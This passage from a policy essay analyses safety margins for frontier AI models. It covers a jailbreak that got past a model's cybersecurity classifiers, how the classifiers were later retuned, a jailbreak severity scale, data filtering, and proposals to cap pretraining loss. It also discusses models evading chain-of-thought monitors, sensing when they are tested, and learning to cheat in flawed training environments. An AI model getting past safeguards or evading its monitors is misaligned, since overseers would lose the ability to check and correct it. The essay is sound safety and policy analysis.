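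Anthropic then worked with the government to train a stricter classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and a new one could get past the classifier more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

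### How far the bypass got

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had breached only the safety margin and had not reached the abilities it protected. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could write the same exploit code. The bypass therefore gave users little that they could not have got from Opus 4.8, unless Opus's own safeguards had stopped it.

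Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer them. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

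A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. That criticism has some force, because Amazon's researchers may have obtained less than their technique allowed, and by 12 June nobody had spent long testing its limits. Anthropic also lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which its classifiers are supposed to block, so part of the result went beyond what the company describes as its margin.

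Unlike NASA with its eroding O-rings, Anthropic had predicted minor jailbreaks before the launch. It also tested its claim by giving the same tasks to other models. There is good evidence that this report revealed no unique danger, but much weaker evidence that no worse jailbreak was within reach, especially given what the British team had achieved in a few days.

### Narrowing the margin again

Anthropic had planned from the start to reduce the number of harmless requests it blocked. Apart from the stricter cybersecurity classifier in July, most of its later changes went in that direction:

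| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with a wide margin and almost all biology blocked |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| August | New biology classifier cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, and cybersecurity interventions fall by about 60% |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches, with wider access to Mythos for vetted organisations |

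Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had rewritten its classifier's rules with expert advice and then retrained the classifier. After the change, Fable 5 could help people interpret lab results or study for a biology exam, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model.

An 85% cut in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or from a smaller margin. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the harmless requests blocked from 1,571 to 225, or 86%, but lets through seven times as many harmful ones. If a better classifier instead gives harmful requests an average score of 4, a threshold of 2 also blocks 225 harmless requests but misses only 2.3 harmful ones, no more than the old classifier missed at a threshold of 1. Reactor operators face the same choice between measuring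 power more accurately and using up reserve. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for how many harmful requests get through, so outsiders can't tell from the fall in fallbacks alone how much of the margin is left.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, cybersecurity interventions fell partly because the rules now let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Requests to search compiled programs for flaws or to test whether a system can be broken into still trigger a fallback.

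The weaker model has also become stronger. Since August, biology requests have fallen back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable's ability in biology, but in the company's September tests, Opus 5 scored 52.3% on one set of programming tasks, against 42.0% for the original Fable 5. Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. Still, a limit set by the weaker model's abilities rises each time Anthropic improves that model.

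Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards. Offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells people who do routine security work to expect "high fallback rates" (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*). It blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of sending them to a fallback model.

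### A standard that moves

After the suspension, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For example, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack rates 4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials rates 0.

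If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the result is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores 0 because every scanner can detect it.

Judging a jailbreak this way is reasonable for one known flaw, because blocking what any scanner can do protects nobody and gets in the way of repairs. But since 2021, attackers have gained more tools that can find Log4Shell, and defenders have learned that they need to fix it. When a second company releases a model that can find unknown flaws, attackers gain another tool, but nobody has fixed those flaws. The second model may add little to the danger from the first, but the total danger has not gone down.

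The margin can therefore shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose each new model lets attackers do 20% more than the best tool already available, and its developer rates that gain as low. After ten releases, attackers can do about six times as much (1.2¹⁰), although no single release looked serious. The normalisation of deviance at NASA was a similar process. Developers' own releases also help set the baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with several of its own models, and its rivals can use Anthropic's models as a baseline for theirs.

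Anthropic's list of prohibited uses offers some protection, because it bans help with ransomware regardless of what other models can do. The final severity rating can also go above the calculated score, but never below it. A developer could limit the drift further by rating each jailbreak twice, once against current tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date, such as June 2026. If the second rating kept climbing while the first stayed low, the developer would at least be able to see the drift.

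Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, sees a related problem in Anthropic's tests for biological risk. Each new model does a little better, and Anthropic then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, without making clear what result would have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz still agrees with the decision on biology for Mythos 5.2 and thinks such judgements usually turn out well.

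### Leaving the knowledge out

Fable still has all of its dangerous abilities, and only classifiers and other safeguards limit access to them. Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning such abilities by removing dangerous material from its training text. A jailbreak can't extract an ability the model never learned, and the limit would still hold if someone stole the model or the developer published it for anyone to download. Fable's classifiers would be useless in both of those cases.

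The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. Then they tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 long books. Methods that try to suppress or remove knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

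These models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and biology may be an unusually favourable case for filtering. Building a biological weapon takes a lot of specialised knowledge, which a filter can find and remove. But hacking skill comes largely from programming skill, and a model trained without any programming text would lose most of its commercial value. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that models can also piece together dangerous abilities from harmless material, and that the same biology helps people develop vaccines.

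Filtering is also slow to adjust, because a developer who filters out too much has to train the model again. By contrast, Anthropic replaced Fable's cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks and loosened its biology classifier two months after the launch. A developer who filters would also need a second model for vetted scientists, whereas Anthropic can serve them with the same model by changing the safeguards.

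Filtering has a more basic limit. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their context, such as in web search results. To prevent this, a developer has to check what the model reads as well as what it learned, which again takes something like a classifier. Fable's classifiers already check files, search results and stored memories along with the user's messages, so a web page can trigger a fallback even when the user's question was harmless.

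## Proposals for a shared ceiling on frontier models

Fable's classifiers limit what customers can do with one company's model, but they don't stop that company or its rivals from building a stronger one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that the leading developers agree on a ceiling for the models themselves. They would promise not to pass a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone.

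### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Testers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. Then

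loss = −(ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.1) / 3 = 1.54

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 4.6, which means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*, a summary on the Chinese site DoNews, lists the losses at which Pachocki saw new abilities appear:

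| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | New, but nobody knows which |

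Pachocki believes that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that later training mostly draws out what a model has already learned. Loss is also a practical measure because it still distinguishes between the newest models, whereas many ordinary tests have become too easy. It falls with better training methods as well as more hardware, so a company can't get round a limit on loss just by using its computers more efficiently.

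### How large the margin would be

Pachocki did not propose a number for the limit. Suppose developers set it at a loss of 0.72, to avoid the abilities expected at 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Falling from 0.72 to 0.70 would have taken about eleven months at the earlier rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the later one.

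There is also little reason to think the danger starts at 0.70. Pachocki extrapolated the window from recent progress, and admits that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The figures show what models could do at each level so far, but setting a safety margin requires an estimate of the level at which the safeguards fail.

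The meaning of a gap of 0.02 also depends on how far loss can fall. Part of any text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have a loss above zero. If that floor is 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the loss that better models could still remove. If it is 0.60, the same step removes 38%. Nobody knows where the floor is, and Pachocki warns that a small fall in loss close to it could bring a large gain in ability.

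### Why the milestone is about monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other programs to check this text for misbehaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to these monitors. He expects existing monitors to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. He links to an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), which found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

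The best reason to limit loss in particular is probably that a lower loss could both increase the load (the model's abilities) and reduce the strength (the safeguards). If it adds 20% to the load and takes 20% off the strength, a safety factor of 1.5 falls to 1.

The milestone would need a pass mark, however. Without one, a developer that wanted to continue could declare its newest monitor a worthy successor. In a reply to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), the writer Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers would have to keep the limit indefinitely or lift it for some reason other than safety.

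### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

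| Model | Loss | Capability index | With a limit at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had different scores (130, 133 and 140) despite having almost the same loss.

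OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and it scored 22 points higher with almost the same loss. Anyone who had set a limit by testing GPT-4o would have needed a margin of at least 22 points to cover the later gains from reinforcement learning at the same loss. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer had a similar problem.

Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is one reason his proposal mentions other measurements. His account of GPT-4 also partly supports a loss limit. If the step-by-step reasoning of o1 and o3 became practical only once the loss fell to about 0.91, a limit at 0.95 might have prevented both models. A loss limit can therefore restrict what reinforcement learning has to build on. But developers would have had to choose 0.95 before they knew what reinforcement learning could do with a model at 0.91.

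### How much progress a loss limit would stop

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that uses a model's release date and the loss of its pretrained base model to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

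At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a loss limit (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

It may not hold for them. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI gained about 24 points a year at nearly constant loss. That is more than three times Ivanov's rate, if Anthropic's index has a similar scale. The period was unusual because developers were just learning to train reasoning models. But a loss limit would give them a strong reason to look for another such advance, so progress at a fixed loss could speed up.

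Kaplan expects this shift towards reinforcement learning and thinks it "may be a more dangerous path". Badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki and Kaplan may both be right, since better pretraining could make models harder to monitor while more reinforcement learning gives them more bad habits. A limit on pretraining alone would then make models easier to monitor but increase their bad habits.

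### Making a model look worse

A limit on how low a model's loss can go would reward developers for making the loss look worse than it should, whereas Goodhart's law usually makes a score look better than it should. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an extreme case. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite.

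An inspector would notice an infinite loss, but a company could use a milder version of the trick. Suppose it trains its model to assign a probability of only e⁻⁵⁰ to a rare kind of token that makes up one in every thousand. Each of these tokens would add 50 to the total loss, so together they would raise the average by about 0.05, and a model with a true loss of 0.75 would score 0.80. At the pace METR measured, that would hide about four months of progress, and the model would lose only its ability to write that kind of token.

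Larsen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors read the training programs and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out anything the company had hidden. Even honest auditors would find some cases hard to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, even though the change also made the loss look worse.

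Kaplan thinks this kind of gaming has almost no downside for the developer. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy, but thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most alternatives.

### Comparing companies that split text differently

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters of code. The first splits them into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total loss of 200. The second splits them into 320 shorter tokens with the same total loss, so its average is only 0.625. If the shared ceiling required an average loss of at least 0.70 per token, only the first model would pass.

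Davidmanheim argued that a simple limit per token would hit Anthropic first, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Three people at OpenAI quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference is easy. The arithmetic supports them on the adjustment, since dividing the total by the number of characters gives both models in the example a score of 0.2. Ivanov made a similar adjustment to compare models from different companies.

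The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test. The third party would have to refresh the text from time to time and keep it secret, because a model trained on it would score too well.

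### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

Developers would also need to know how fast loss is falling, and critics have questioned the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz says the curve may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens that are each harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o was a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than the fall from 0.91 to 0.904 suggests. The curve would then be too flat in its early years, and the acceleration in 2026 would look sharper than it was.

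Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life rule for agents, suspects the shape may be an artefact of the measurement. One concern is that OpenAI tests on code, and newer models train on more code, so they could improve at predicting it without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov checked this with the downloadable models by measuring loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The three measures agreed closely, and the estimate of 52% hardly changed. This counts against Ord's explanation but does not rule it out for OpenAI's models, which Ivanov could not test.

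OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and the models' other achievements in 2026 suggest it could be real. But the exact rate determines how long a safety margin lasts. If the true rate is half METR's figure, a gap of 0.02 lasts three months instead of seven weeks.

### Progress stored behind the limit

An overhang is progress that builds up unused behind a limit. Companies that can't train a better model can still work on improving their training methods. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in these methods as early as 2027, partly from AI itself.

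Suppose better methods account for half of the current fall in loss of 0.156 a year, and a limit holds every model at a loss of 0.76 for a year while researchers keep improving their methods. Those improvements would lower the loss by about 0.08 once used, so the next model after the limit ends could have a loss of 0.68. It would go through the whole window in one step, and developers would meet all its new abilities at once instead of over several months. Someone could also steal the unused methods and use them while everyone else kept to the agreement.

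Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They reply that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay. In the example, the world would have had an extra year to work on monitoring before a model at 0.68 appeared. If developers raised the limit gradually, the jump might never happen. Nearly every way of slowing AI down creates some overhang. If companies move computers from building models to safety research, for instance, they can later move them back.

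The group considers a loss limit worse than several other proposals and does not expect a limit on loss alone to slow progress for long. It thinks further training could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. The group would be much keener on the proposal if companies also agreed to limit progress in training methods. That would address the overhang directly, but auditors would find it harder to check methods than to measure a finished model, because a better method may exist only in a researcher's notes.

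### Measuring more than loss

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. On overall capability, o3 would have ranked above GPT-4.5. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest to what a safety margin requires, because it is measured against a particular safeguard.

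These measures have problems that loss avoids. Tests of overall capability get too easy as models improve, and they depend on good elicitation. A model that knows it is being tested might also hide its skill at evading monitors. But if one measure is wrong, another might still trigger the limit, and a company would find it harder to game all of them than just one.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, which is more than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's rating for misalignment.

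### Who would set, check and raise the limit

Pachocki's proposal came after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to slow down together. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, left open how to measure the pace, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Kaplan suggests combining the new measures with Amodei's proposal for the period after a new model finishes training.

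On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set out a broader principle in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on AI's capabilities relative to people, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They mention perplexity as a measure of progress. But a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code has no obvious human equivalent, so it can't be used to tell how far a model is above or below human ability.

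A law could go further than an agreement between companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposals would divide control differently:

| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | When it can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
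| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measures | Developers jointly | Nobody named | When monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Altman and Brockman | Ability relative to people | Developers jointly | No outside body named | When developers demonstrate adequate safeguards |
| Larsen and colleagues | Pretraining loss, ideally also training methods | Developers, through a common standard | A third party with technical auditors | After a few months at the earliest |
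| SAFE AI Act | The speed of capability growth | The US government | Government evaluators inside companies | It limits speed rather than a fixed level |

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Without them, the companies that profit from a higher limit would set it, measure themselves against it and decide when to raise it. A reactor's owner also wants to run it at higher power, but has to convince the NRC first. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) regards Altman and Brockman's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea itself, since a limit that rises with the safeguards can still hold a company back, but the worry is fair if the company alone decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

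OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its best models for about eleven days in September, which shows that it will sometimes stop despite the setback. A company can start and end a short pause like this on its own, but a shared ceiling would have to stay in place for as long as the monitoring was inadequate.

The SAFE AI Act has the strongest checks but might come too late. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would drop by 0.23 in that time. The successors to a model with a loss of 0.76 would then have a loss of about 0.53, far below the window that worries Pachocki.

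### The case against any ceiling

A ceiling delays useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Altman and Brockman themselves call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which is already helping people find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. If nobody trains a model that would have found a treatment a year earlier, patients will die whom that treatment would have saved.

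A ceiling also limits only the companies that agree to it. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026 because it feared that less careful developers would set the pace. A group of companies could face the same pressure if a rival outside the agreement caught up with them, and stolen training methods would help the rival catch up.

Others object to limiting what models can do. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) proposes instead to test how agents behave in isolated environments and whether they respect their access limits. Stein-Perlman wants to slow AI down but considers a capability ceiling a fundamentally bad way to do it, and prefers to cap the computing power companies use or make them wait before deploying a new model. Davidmanheim thinks developers should start by stopping all training until they have agreed on rules.

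The harms from delay and from rivals catching up both grow with time, so they are much stronger objections to an open-ended ceiling than to one lasting a few months. A three-month limit on loss would delay progress by at most three months, and by about six weeks if Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies. That is a modest sacrifice if researchers use the time to build better monitors. Pachocki expects monitoring to fall behind pretraining without such a limit, but he has not estimated how long it would take to develop a successor to today's monitors. If it takes several years, the companies would need a much stronger agreement than the one he has proposed.
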